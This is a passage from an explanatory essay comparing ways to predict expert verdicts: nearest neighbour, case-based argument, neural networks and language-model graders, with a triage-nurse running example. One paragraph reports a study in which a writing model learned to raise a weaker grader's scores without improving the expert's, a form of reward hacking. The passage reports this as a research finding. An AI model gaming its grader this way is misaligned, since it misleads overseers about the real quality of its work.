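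In one example, the closest match to a painter's answer was "Apprentice Carpenter Painter", which was coded as a carpenter's apprentice. But seven of the 15 closest matches were coded as construction painters, the correct category, and their scores totalled 261, against 72 for the next category. The confidence score was the top category's total divided by the sum of the top two totals, or 261/(261 + 72) = 0.78.

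The industry version instead used the probability *p* with which each shared word, or pair of words, pointed to the stored answer's own category. It combined these probabilities as 1 − Π(1 − p). "Shop" and "machinist" point to general machinery with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.29, and the pair with 0.93. A stored answer from that industry that shares both words therefore scores 1 − 0.76 × 0.71 × 0.07 = 0.96. Because a stored case's own verdict affects how near it is rated, an auditor who looks at the nearest cases should know that the program chose them partly for their verdicts.

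Creecy and Masand also report that when experts added phrases and rules to improve the hand-built system, they were often surprised to find that their changes made little difference or made the results worse. With stored cases, a correction means adding or removing an example.

The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbour. The four person-months exclude the work of coding 132,247 answers, although the expert system also needed those answers for testing. The test cases came from the same 1980 sample as the stored cases, while the expert system relied on the wording in the clerks' manuals. Masand also worked for Thinking Machines, which made the computer.

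The result doesn't hold everywhere. On Ben-David and Frank's loan cases, nearest neighbour at its default settings gave the correct grade 35.4% of the time, against 43.3% for the hand-built program and 29.2% for always choosing the most common grade. Ben-David and Frank concluded that very few of the inputs affected the grade. When a distance measure counts every input equally, the irrelevant ones can determine which cases are close, which probably explains much of the poor result. The census team had weighted its words to avoid this problem, and it had over 300 times as many cases.

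### Arguing from past cases

Nearest neighbour stops once it has produced a verdict. Case-based reasoning adds a check by a person and a way of learning from it. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe its usual cycle, which would go like this for the new patient:

1. Retrieve the most similar cases, such as the four surrounding patients.
2. Reuse their verdicts to propose a score of 66.
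3. Revise the proposal. The nurse examines the patient and decides on 60.
4. Retain the result as a tenth labelled case.

The third step is essential for an audit, because if the system stores its own proposals before a nurse has checked them, later verdicts will be based on scores that no expert gave.

Chemists reason in a similar way when they estimate a substance's toxicity from tested substances that resemble it. Lawyers do it with precedents, which are past decisions that guide later ones, and legal reasoning inspired a formal version in which cases argue against each other. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, describe each case by a set of yes-or-no features and start from a default verdict. One case attacks another if:

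- their verdicts differ;
- it has all the other case's features, and usually more; and
- no case with the same verdict as the attacker lies between them in detail.

The method ignores any past case that has a feature the new case lacks. It accepts every remaining case that nothing attacks, then keeps adding cases that the accepted ones defend by attacking their attackers, until there are no more to add. If the default is among the accepted cases, it is the verdict.

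Suppose the default is "wait". A past patient with a fever was labelled "see now", and this case overrides the default. Another patient had a fever after a recent vaccination and was labelled "wait", and this case overrides the fever case. A new patient with a fever and a recent vaccination therefore waits. A patient with a fever and a headache is seen now, because the vaccination case does not apply and the fever case still overrides the default. A nurse can follow this reasoning and challenge it by producing another case.

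Paulino-Passos and Toni compared this method with decision trees. Because real data also contain ages and counts, they fitted a tree first and used its questions as the yes-or-no features. On 6,172 people from the COMPAS data, the argument method predicted reoffending correctly 66.3% of the time and the trees 67.5%. On 2,000 simulated claims for a welfare benefit, both were right more than 99% of the time. The labels in both datasets are not expert verdicts.

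The argument models were much smaller than the trees, averaging 13 nodes on the COMPAS data, or eight with a variant of the method, against 143 for the trees. However, the size of the trees varied greatly between runs, and rule lists can also be very small, as Rudin's three CORELS rules show. Explanations of single verdicts had about 12 nodes with the main argument method, against six for the path through a tree. With the variant, they were about the same size as the tree paths. Each node in an argument model corresponds to at least one real case, unlike a question in a tree. Nobody tested whether people found the disputes easier to understand.

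### Who decides what counts as similar

A common objection to all these methods is that the distance measure hides value judgements, such as the medical decision of how to weigh fever against breathlessness. If the builder averages the three nearest patients and counts 1.5 °C as equal to 10 breaths, the scores are 45, 65 and 80, the average is 63 and the new patient is classed as "see now". If the builder forgets to rescale the inputs, which could be due to one missing line of code, one degree counts the same as one breath. The patient with 37 °C and 25 breaths then replaces the one with 38.5 °C and 35 breaths among the nearest three, the average falls to 47 and the new patient waits.

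One reply is to use the experts' verdicts to learn the distance. In the nurse's scores, starting from the patient in the middle of the table, 10 more breaths add 35 points and 1.5 °C adds 20, so breathing should probably count for more than it does in the grid. A learned distance can also pick up differences that most people would miss, such as the one between "attorney" and "attorneys". In the census data, 98% of the answers containing "attorneys" belonged to legal services, but only 68% of those containing "attorney" did.

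When the distance is learned from the experts' verdicts, the value judgement is theirs rather than the builder's, and any prejudice in the verdicts carries over into the distance. A learned distance can also be harder to interpret. Poché and colleagues describe an approach that runs both inputs through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the values in its last hidden layer. The nearest cases are still real cases, but a person may not see why the model treats them as similar. If two objects are both red and round, for example, a person might assume the model matched them by colour when it had used shape.

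Moghaddass and Rudin question whether a single distance measure should be used. Someone with a heart condition and a sports injury may resemble some past patients in the first respect and others in the second. Their method chooses both the relevant past patients and the features that matter for each comparison, so a doctor can see that one case was chosen for the heart condition and another for the injury.

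Legal scholars have argued about the same problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites an objection from Cass Sunstein, who himself defends reasoning by analogy. Sunstein writes that "[e]verything is similar in infinite ways to everything else", so analogy needs a theory of which similarities matter, and analogy cannot supply that theory. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son to do the same. The son can't tell from the example alone which parts of it to copy.

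Sunstein's main reply is that general principles are no better. They are too inflexible to balance everything that matters, and a judge can use a broad one to justify almost any result. He cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Bell*, which allowed compulsory sterilisation based on a very general principle of public welfare. People can also agree that a case was rightly decided while disagreeing about why, which makes cases useful where experts have different theories. He later conceded that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that analogy needs some theory.

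Developers of AI models face this choice between principles and cases. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles. In one experiment the only principle was roughly to do what is "good for humanity", which left the model to interpret the phrase. A team at the University of Washington proposes a library of cases instead. Experts name the details that would change the right answer, such as a user's age. A language model then writes versions of each case that differ only in that detail, and members of the public judge the responses. Caputo, who has since started working with the team, objects that the experts' choice of details already limits which similarities the model can learn. He favours combining principles with decided cases that show what the principles mean. Varying one detail at a time would also help with the nurse's distance. If she scored one patient at several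 breathing rates and then at several temperatures, her scores would show how she trades one off against the other.

Precedents can sometimes settle a case without a measure of distance. If one person wins a case, anyone whose case is at least as strong in every respect should win too. To apply this to the nurse's patients, we need only assume that more fever or faster breathing never makes a patient less urgent. The new patient is worse on both measures than the patient who scored 45 and better on both than the one who scored 95, so the new score must lie between 45 and 95, which leaves the verdict open. But if the senior colleague raises the 45 to 55, the verdict must be "see now", whichever distance formula the builder prefers.

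The assumption has limits, because an abnormally low temperature can also be an emergency. Real data also rarely fit it. Paulino-Passos and Toni cite an analysis that applied a rule of this kind to the COMPAS data and found only 8% of the cases consistent with it. Expert verdicts might be more consistent, because the COMPAS labels record what people did after their release, and nobody was trying to keep those labels consistent.

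### Verdicts that cannot be averaged

Averaging the nurse's scores assumes that the step from 45 to 55 is as large as the step from 85 to 95. Many expert verdicts, like the four levels of urgency used by the Swedish ambulance nurses, have an order but no fixed distance between levels. Others, like census occupation codes, have no order. Carpenters' apprentices are coded 569 and construction painters 579, but 574 is not halfway between the two trades. Averaging can also be dangerous, because if half the stored drivers steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average would steer the car into the obstacle.

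The usual solution is to count each case as a vote for its verdict, as the census program did. With the bilinear weights, the new patient gets 0.64 for "see now" and 0.36 for "wait". If the verdicts are ordered levels, a weighted median uses their order without assuming equal steps between them. Voting loses some information, because a patient who scored 45 and one who scored 10 both count as "wait". The argument method does no arithmetic on verdicts, but Paulino-Passos and Toni's version can only choose between two verdicts.

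### When the experts contradict each other

If two nurses scored identical patients 30 and 70, the nearest-neighbour prediction for the next such patient may depend on which case comes first in the file. Averaging gives 50, a score neither nurse chose. With a noise variance added to the diagonal of **K**, a Gaussian process can allow for disagreement and no longer has to match every label exactly. The builder then has to decide how much of the disagreement to treat as noise.

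Paulino-Passos and Toni tested three ways of handling contradictory cases. On the COMPAS data, keeping them all gave an average accuracy of 49%, deleting the conflicting pairs gave 57%, and using the majority verdict for each set of features gave 64%. Many of these contradictions arose because people with different ages and records had the same answers to the tree's yes-or-no questions. An auditor should therefore check whether the cases really are identical before using the majority verdict.

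In the census example, eight of the 15 closest matches had just "Painter" as the job title, and clerks had given them three different codes. The clerks may have disagreed, but they also saw each person's industry and daily duties, which could justify different codes for the same title.

When experts really disagree, a library of cases can preserve the disagreement if the builder stores every verdict instead of a consensus. If a new patient resembles one of the ambulance cases that divided the Swedish nurses, the system could show how the nurses voted and leave the decision to a person.

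## The case for neural networks

Experts often judge photographs, recordings or pages of text, and proponents of neural networks argue that no list of questions captures this kind of judgement. They also argue that people can trust a predictor based on its test results, as they already do with drugs and doctors.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a project from the 1970s that shows how much work a decision tree can take when the inputs are raw. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine. The evidence was each compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments after it has been broken up. A trained chemist had to examine each spectrum painstakingly, and the agency could not get enough chemists. Breiman, who helped invent CART, built a tree that was right 95% of the time, but only after he had researched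 the signs of chlorine and designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the tree to choose from. (The labels were the compounds' known structures, not chemists' verdicts.)

A network can find useful patterns in the raw input during training, so nobody has to write the questions. Breiman reports that a single decision tree misread 17.1% of handwritten postcode digits, each a 256-pixel image, while a neural network misread 5.1%. Engineers had designed that network specially for the task, so it still required human effort.

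Breiman also argues against discarding measurements, because each may contain a little information and the small amounts can add up. Frenkel's kidney tree used four of about 40 measurements, and Breiman would rather keep the other 36 as well. In one of his examples, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used the activity of all 4,682 measured genes to classify 81 lymphoma samples with few errors. Random forests were usually his best predictors, so his argument supports unreadable predictors in general more than neural networks in particular.

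### Trust based on tests

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how their data arose. He sided with the other 2%, who treat the process as unknown and judge a predictor by its accuracy on test cases. He believed that a model with poor predictions is also a poor explanation of the process, even if it is easy to read.

He illustrates this with 155 hepatitis patients, labelled by whether they survived. Logistic regression, a standard readable model, was wrong for 17.4% of them, compared with 20.6% for simply predicting that everyone would survive. It ranked two measurements as the most important, but a model using only those two was wrong for 22.9%. A random forest ranked two different measurements highest. Either of these alone was enough to bring the error down to 14.3%, so a doctor who trusted the logistic regression would have been misled about which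 measurements matter most.

Medicine already relies on tests more than on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Expert judgement, like a neural network, is hard to inspect. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses relies on experience that nobody else can check, and the reasons the doctor gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to the decision. If an unreadable predictor makes fewer mistakes than a readable one, insisting on the readable one means more patients get the wrong diagnosis.

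Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a hospital should likewise use a predictor only for decisions it has been tested on. The tests should use data from varied settings and compare the predictor with current practice, and the hospital should keep checking the predictor once it is in use.

A well-known network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why it matters which decision a network is used for. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, which was correct because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who needed intensive care would have turned away people in serious danger. Defenders of networks point out that nobody had tested the network for that decision. This won't reassure an auditor much, since the usual test on held-back patients would have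 counted those predictions as correct.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unreadable algorithms that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By that standard, a network could suggest a score to a triage nurse but should not send patients home by itself.

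### How a network learns from labels

Take a network for the nine patients with two inputs, eight hidden units and one output. It's convenient to rescale the inputs first, with T = (temperature − 38.5)/1.5 and B = (breaths − 25)/10, so that the labelled patients all have values of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit multiplies T and B by its own weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the eight results plus another constant:

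score = c + Σ aⱼ · r(uⱼT + vⱼB + bⱼ), where r(x) is the larger of x and 0

The eight hidden units have three adjustable numbers each, or 24 in all. The eight output weights and the final constant bring the total to 33 parameters. Calculating the score from the inputs with the formula is called the forward pass.

Training then goes like this:

1. Give the parameters small random values.
2. Run the forward pass for every labelled patient.
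3. Calculate the loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the nurse's. A common choice is the average squared error, L = (1/n) Σ (scoreᵢ − labelᵢ)².
4. Calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Backpropagation does this efficiently by working back from the output with the chain rule.
5. Move each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.
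6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, often thousands of times, until the error stops falling.

Here is a finished network that reproduces all nine of the nurse's scores. It's written by hand so that the arithmetic is easy to check, and the eighth hidden unit has an output weight of zero:

score = 45 + 20r(T) − 15r(−T) + 35r(B) − 25r(−B) − 5r(T + B − 1) + 5r(−T − B − 1) + 5r(B − T − 1)

The new patient, with 39.1 °C and 29 breaths, has T = 0.4 and B = 0.4. Only r(T) and r(B) are above zero, so the score is 45 + 8 + 14 = 67, which means "see now".

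The same network shows how a correction spreads. Suppose the senior colleague again raises the score from 45 to 55 for the patient with 38.5 °C and 25 breaths. That patient has T = B = 0, so every hidden unit gives zero and only the final constant has a nonzero gradient. The gradient of this patient's squared error is 2 × (45 − 55) = −20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the constant and the patient's score both rise from 45 to 47.

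But the constant is part of every patient's score. If training continued on this patient alone until the score reached 55, all the other scores would rise by 10 too. The patient with 40 °C and 15 breaths would go from 40 to 50 and become "see now", although nobody had disputed that patient's original label. Developers therefore need to include the other cases when they retrain, and rerun the test cases afterwards.

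### Nine scores and 33 parameters

Many different networks fit perfectly, because there are 33 parameters and only nine scores to match. Replacing 20r(T) with 40r(T − 0.5) and 35r(B) with 70r(B − 0.5) gives another one. The new terms have the same values as the old ones when T and B are −1, 0 or 1, so all nine scores stay the same. For the new patient, however, both new terms are zero, so the score is 45 and the patient waits.

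In the first network, the score climbs faster above 38.5 °C and 25 breaths. In the second, it stays level until 39.25 °C and 30 breaths, then climbs steeply. Both networks have a loss of zero, so training would stop at either, and the nurse's labels give no reason to prefer one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on test cases of the usual kind. They analysed very large networks trained on labels that came from a formula. The hidden units were random and fixed, so training adjusted only the output weights. If there are at least as many hidden units as labelled cases, those weights alone can fit every label. Two such networks with different random units had practically the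 same error on ordinary test cases. Yet a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, could triple that error while hardly affecting the other network's.

Very small networks have the same problem. Breiman trained such a network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

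D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in networks designed for practical use. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a task usually labelled by people who grade the images. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera they had not been trained on than on the 3,712 ordinary test photographs. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability for the new type, so the ordinary test would not have shown a clinic how reliable its network would be with a new camera.

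Networks can give different answers even on ordinary inputs. The same researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seeds, and all had an accuracy close to 75.9%. On average, two of these networks gave different answers for 16% of the test images. When the researchers heavily pixelated the images, the standard deviation in accuracy rose from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

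Trees have this problem too, but experts can read several small trees and choose the one that makes medical sense. They mostly have to choose between networks by testing them.

### Averaging and constraints

One response is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. The two hand-written networks' predictions for the new patient average 56 but differ by 22 points, which is a good reason to abstain and ask the nurse. D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles are effective at detecting inputs unlike the training data and at making predictions for them less confident.

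Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same cases can share a mistake. An average also includes predictions from networks that behave badly on new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues therefore warn that an average won't necessarily do better than one carefully chosen network.

To choose carefully, the builder needs requirements beyond matching the labels. One could be the earlier assumption that more fever never makes a patient less urgent. The first network satisfies this rule, but the second doesn't. For a patient taking 34 breaths a minute, the second network's score falls from 73 at 38.5 °C to 71 at 39.25 °C. Testing the nine labelled patients wouldn't reveal this small fault. Rejecting the second network still doesn't settle the new patient's verdict, because both "wait" and "see now" are consistent with the rule.

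Such requirements need not make a predictor less accurate. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predicted kidney injury from hospital records, with later outcomes as the labels. Shifting the time of day in the records changed the predicted risks, by different amounts in networks that differed only in their random seed. The hour probably reflected hospital routine more than the patients' health. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the timestamps was just as accurate on ordinary test cases.

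Shifting the clock in this way is a stress test, which is designed to check one particular requirement. Good stress tests are the strongest response to underspecification, but someone has to think of the right ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test is often a poor predictor of performance on another. For some small networks, software can instead prove that a requirement holds for every input in a given range.

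### Language models as expert graders

Developers now often use a language model, a large neural network trained on text, to grade work as an expert would. The model reads an essay or a business plan and returns a score. There are three common ways to make its scores more like an expert's:

- **Rubric:** the developer writes the expert's criteria into the prompt, the text that the model receives.
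- **Labelled examples:** the prompt includes work that the expert has already scored, sometimes retrieved because it resembles the new piece.
- **Fine-tuning:** the developer continues training the model on the expert's verdicts, using gradient steps like those above.

A rubric in a prompt doesn't bind a language model the way a decision tree's rules bind the tree. If the rule is that anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute should be seen now, the nurse's tree can never give "wait" to a patient taking 35, but a language model with that rule in its prompt can. The rule is part of the model's input and affects the calculation, often as intended, but the forward pass has no separate step that checks the verdict against it.

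Putting retrieved examples in a model's prompt also resembles interpolation. In the bilinear calculation, the patient who scored 45 has a weight of 0.36 in the new patient's score, and anyone can check it. When the same case is in a prompt, nobody has set its weight. An auditor can delete the case and run the model again to see whether the verdict changes, but the result may not hold for the next patient.

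Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how well a language model could imitate individual experts. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals based on patents. They judged six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers adapted a model with 8 billion parameters to each expert separately and tested it on 438 proposals in total. They also tried model editing, which changes selected weights to insert information, in this case the expert's professional background. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert, with each expert counting equally in the average:

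| Method | Average | Lowest expert | Highest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a description of each quality | 16% | 2% | 34% |
| Prompt with a few of the expert's scores added | 27% | 11% | 44% |
| Model editing with the expert's background | 29% | 20% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% | 22% | 46% |

Even the best method, model editing, produced exact matches for only 28% of scores, although exact agreement is a strict standard and another 31% were one point away. The base model dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these figures are not an upper limit for language models.

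When the researchers added each expert's stated criteria to the edited information, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. This fits the soybean results, in which experts' rules did worse than rules induced from their verdicts. However, the researchers put the criteria into the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a rubric in a prompt would fail. They also collected the criteria after the scoring, so some may have been rationalisations.

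When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little. But if experts match their own earlier scores only some of the time, no predictor can be expected to match them every time. The model also did much worse on some qualities than others. With editing, it averaged 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness, which depends more on knowledge outside the proposal.

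Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared rubrics, examples and fine-tuning in a harder setting, where another model was learning to get high grades. Their "expert" was a stronger language model rather than a person. A weaker model graded short stories in its place, and a writing model trained on those grades. Ye and Benton then measured how much the stories improved according to the expert's grades, as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades.

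With only the expert's grading instructions, the weaker grader achieved 8% of that improvement. Rubrics written by the expert raised this to at most 35%, and examples chosen for each story topic did about as well. Fine-tuning on the expert's written feedback and scores achieved around 80%, using up to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training. In a second experiment, on plans for AI safety research, rubrics did no better than the original instructions, while fine-tuning achieved the full improvement.

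After the first round, the grader's scores for the stories came close to the maximum, but the expert's scores stopped improving even though the researchers kept updating the grader's rubric. The writing model had learned to raise the grader's scores without raising the expert's. The grader may have ignored its rubric, or the rubric may have left out something the expert cared about. An auditor would have trouble finding either fault by reading the rubric.

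Fine-tuning matched the expert most closely in both studies, but it leaves no rubric or examples in the prompt for an auditor to read. If a hospital needs a rule to hold every time, it has to apply the rule outside the network. For example, a language model could extract the breathing rate from the ambulance notes, and ordinary code could then mark everyone above 30 as "see now". The model could still misread the rate, but a nurse can check the rate against the notes.

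## Inputs no expert has labelled, and how their number grows

The nurse has never scored a patient who takes four breaths a minute, or one with a temperature of 41.5 °C. Any predictor of expert verdicts will eventually receive inputs like these. Some people want it to answer anyway, because a good rule should hold beyond the cases it came from, while others want it to abstain. People also disagree about whether a better method can avoid the enormous number of labels that many inputs seem to require.

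### Filling the grid

The nurse's table has three temperatures and three breathing rates, so it has 3² = 9 cells. With *d* inputs at three levels each, a full grid needs 3^d labels:

| Inputs | Labels for a full grid | Expert time at five minutes a label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 4,900 hours |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 290 million hours |

The Swedish ambulance nurses took just over two minutes a case, but experts working at that speed still couldn't label every case in the bottom row. A computer can fill a huge table, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but experts can't. Even if each of the 41 signs that the Brisbane doctors recorded had only two possible values, there would be 2.2 trillion combinations.

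Multilinear interpolation also has to look up 2^d corners for every verdict, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Simplex interpolation cuts each cell of the grid into triangles, or their equivalent in more dimensions, and uses only the *d* + 1 corners of the piece that contains the new input. The patient with 39.1 °C and 29 breaths a minute lies on a diagonal of the cell, four tenths of the way from the case that scored 45 to the case that scored 95. Cutting the cell along this diagonal gives 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 95 = 65, and cutting it along the other diagonal gives 67, compared with the bilinear score of 66.

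An auditor would much rather read the simplex method's 11 precedents than 1,024. But the method only saves arithmetic, not the experts' time, because the next patient could fall in any cell and so the grid still needs all 59,049 labels.

Nearest neighbour and Gaussian processes can be used with whatever labelled cases are available, without a grid. This helps because real patients cluster in a small part of the possible combinations of inputs. However, the gaps in coverage fall in irregular places, which makes them harder to spot than an empty cell in a table.

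### When only a few inputs matter

People who favour trees reply that most inputs are irrelevant. A tree like Frenkel's, with at most four yes-or-no questions on any path, has no more than 16 leaves, however many inputs are recorded.

A counting argument shows how many labels this can save. Suppose an expert who never contradicts herself judges cases described by 40 yes-or-no inputs. If her verdict can depend on the inputs in any way, her answer for one combination reveals nothing about the others, so the builder needs a label for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion.

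Suppose her verdict depends on only four of the inputs, but nobody knows which. There are 91,390 ways to choose four inputs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for each choice, which makes about 6 billion candidates. A candidate that is wrong for more than 5% of patients has at most a 0.95^m chance of matching her verdicts on *m* randomly chosen patients. For 500 patients, the chance that any such candidate matches all her verdicts is at most 6 billion × 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.04. So there is a 96% chance that every candidate that fits all 500 labels is right for at least 95% of similar patients. Collecting those labels would take about 42 hours.

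The saving comes from the assumption about the expert. A tree gains nothing when every input matters. The extreme example is parity, where the verdict is "see now" if an odd number of signs are abnormal. One more abnormal sign always reverses the verdict, so the tree must test every sign before any leaf can be right. It therefore needs 2^d leaves for d signs, or 1,024 for ten. A network can compute the same verdict with ten hidden units. If S is the number of abnormal signs, the output is r(S) − 2r(S − 1) + 2r(S − 2) and so on, which alternates between 0 and 1, though training might not find those weights. A triage nurse wouldn't use parity, but she may well weigh ten signs against each other, and a tree handles that badly too.

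### Smooth judgements

Expert scores usually change gradually as the inputs change, which is a weaker assumption than that the scores depend on only four inputs. Suppose a builder has *n* labelled cases with *d* inputs each, and predicts a patient's score by averaging the cases within a distance *h* of the patient. If the true score has a limited slope, using these neighbours instead of the patient causes a squared error of roughly h². The number of neighbours is proportional to n·h^d, so random inconsistency in their labels adds a squared error of roughly 1/(n·h^d). A smaller *h* reduces the first error but increases the second. They balance when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the total squared error then shrinks as n^(−2/(2+d)).

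The general formula is n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness. A β of 1 corresponds to a limited slope, and a β of 2 means that the slope itself changes gradually. Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this rate is optimal, so no method can improve on it for all functions of that smoothness. To halve the squared error, a builder has to multiply the number of cases by:

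| Inputs | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 64 |

Because the rate is optimal, faster convergence requires stronger assumptions about the function, as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) points out. This applies to neural networks too.

### Judgements made of simpler parts

A useful assumption is that the effects of fever and fast breathing on the nurse's score add up. Under this assumption, five of the nine labels are enough to predict the other four. The five belong to the patient with 37 °C and 15 breaths, who scored 10, and the four patients who differ from that one in only one input. The predicted scores for the other four patients are 40, 60, 80 and 100. The nurse gave them 45, 65, 80 and 95, so all four verdicts would be right.

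With ten inputs at three levels, a builder who trusts this assumption needs 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 labels, less than two hours' work, instead of 59,049. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) credits Stone with the corresponding result for scattered cases, which is that the optimal rate when the effects add up is the same as for a single input. With β = 1, halving the squared error therefore takes 2.8 times as many cases however many inputs there are, and this does not require a neural network.

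The effects of different inputs can't always be added together. For example, a fever matters less after a recent vaccination. A more flexible assumption is that the expert combines a few inputs at a time. She might judge infection from temperature and pulse, judge breathlessness from breathing rate and oxygen level, and then weigh the two judgements. *Position* (2025) calls such functions compositionally sparse, because each step depends on only a few variables.

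Deep networks do better on such functions. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed that suitably designed networks achieve the optimal rate, apart from logarithmic factors. (ReLU replaces negative values with zero.) The hardest step determines the rate. If every step has two inputs and β = 1, halving the squared error takes about four times as many cases, whether the expert sees ten inputs or twenty. Wavelets, an older method that builds a function from small local waves, can't match this. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a network can use the structure without anyone selecting inputs beforehand, which avoids the bias that selection can introduce.

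The advantage still depends on how the expert thinks. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that, without further assumptions, the growth in cases affects deep networks too. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with d inputs, keeping the network's error below ε on a curved target takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore takes 2^d times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs.

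Fewer labelled cases may also be enough when inputs move together. Fever, pulse and breathing rate often rise at the same time, so twenty measurements may vary in only three or so independent ways. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that this smaller number then determines how the rate at which a network's error falls depends on the number of inputs. Halving the squared error takes about six times as many cases when that number is three, compared with 2,048 times as many when it is twenty. The proof applies to the network that fits the labels best, which training may not find. It also covers only patients who follow the pattern, so it gives no guarantee for someone with a high fever and an unusually slow pulse.

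Builders can test these assumptions before relying on them. After collecting 21 labels for an additive model, they could ask the expert to label another 20 random combinations and measure how far the model's sums are from her labels. They could also ask for her intermediate judgements. Combining twenty inputs two at a time takes 19 steps, and filling in a three-by-three table for each step requires 171 labels.

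### Four breaths a minute

All these rates apply to regions that the labelled cases cover. An opioid overdose can slow someone's breathing to four breaths a minute, which is life-threatening, but in the nurse's nine cases, slower breathing always made a patient less urgent. The table shows what each predictor does with a patient taking four breaths a minute at 38.5 °C, and with the very hot, fast-breathing patient from earlier. The two networks are the hand-written ones.

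| Predictor | 38.5 °C, 4 breaths | 41.5 °C, 45 breaths |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Wait | See now |
| Nearest neighbour | 20, from a case 1.1 steps away | 95, from a case 1.4 steps away |
| Bilinear interpolation | No score | No score |
| Gaussian process | 34, standard deviation 23 | 69, standard deviation 26 |
| Network that gave the 39.1 °C patient 67 | −2 | 140 |
| Network that gave the 39.1 °C patient 45 | −2 | 195 |

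No method could have learned the right verdict on the overdose patient from those nine labels. Every method that answers gets this patient wrong, but the methods differ in whether they give a warning.

The tree gives no warning that this patient is unlike the labelled cases. A leaf gives the same verdict however far an input is from those cases, so the path for this patient looks as ordinary as the path for someone with a cold. Constant answers are also often poor. In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), random forests predicted constants outside their training data and did worst of the four methods whenever the test inputs moved well beyond it.

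Bilinear interpolation gives no score because the patient lies outside every cell of the grid. An auditor should check that the software returns no score, since a programmer may have made it use the nearest edge of the grid, which would give 20. If someone has set a limit, nearest neighbour can abstain based on its distance, and the Gaussian process can abstain based on its standard deviation, which was only 5 for the patient at 39.1 °C.

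The networks give scores that don't exist on the nurse's scale. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes "arbitrary behavior wherever information is missing" to flexible methods in general, but ReLU networks follow a pattern. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that their predictions turn into nearly straight lines almost as soon as the inputs leave the range of the training data, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This works if the expert's judgement is itself a weighted sum and the labelled cases extend in every direction. For most curved functions, including one where very slow breathing is an emergency, the line goes in the wrong direction.

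Turning such a score into a probability makes the problem worse. One common formula, 1/(1 + e^(−(score − 50)/10)), converts −2 into a 0.5% chance of "see now", so the network is 99.5% confident that the overdose patient can wait. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, one class's lead over the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. Refusing to answer when confidence is low therefore won't catch these inputs. Networks built from bumps centred on the training cases, which are closely related to interpolation, instead move towards equal probabilities for every class.

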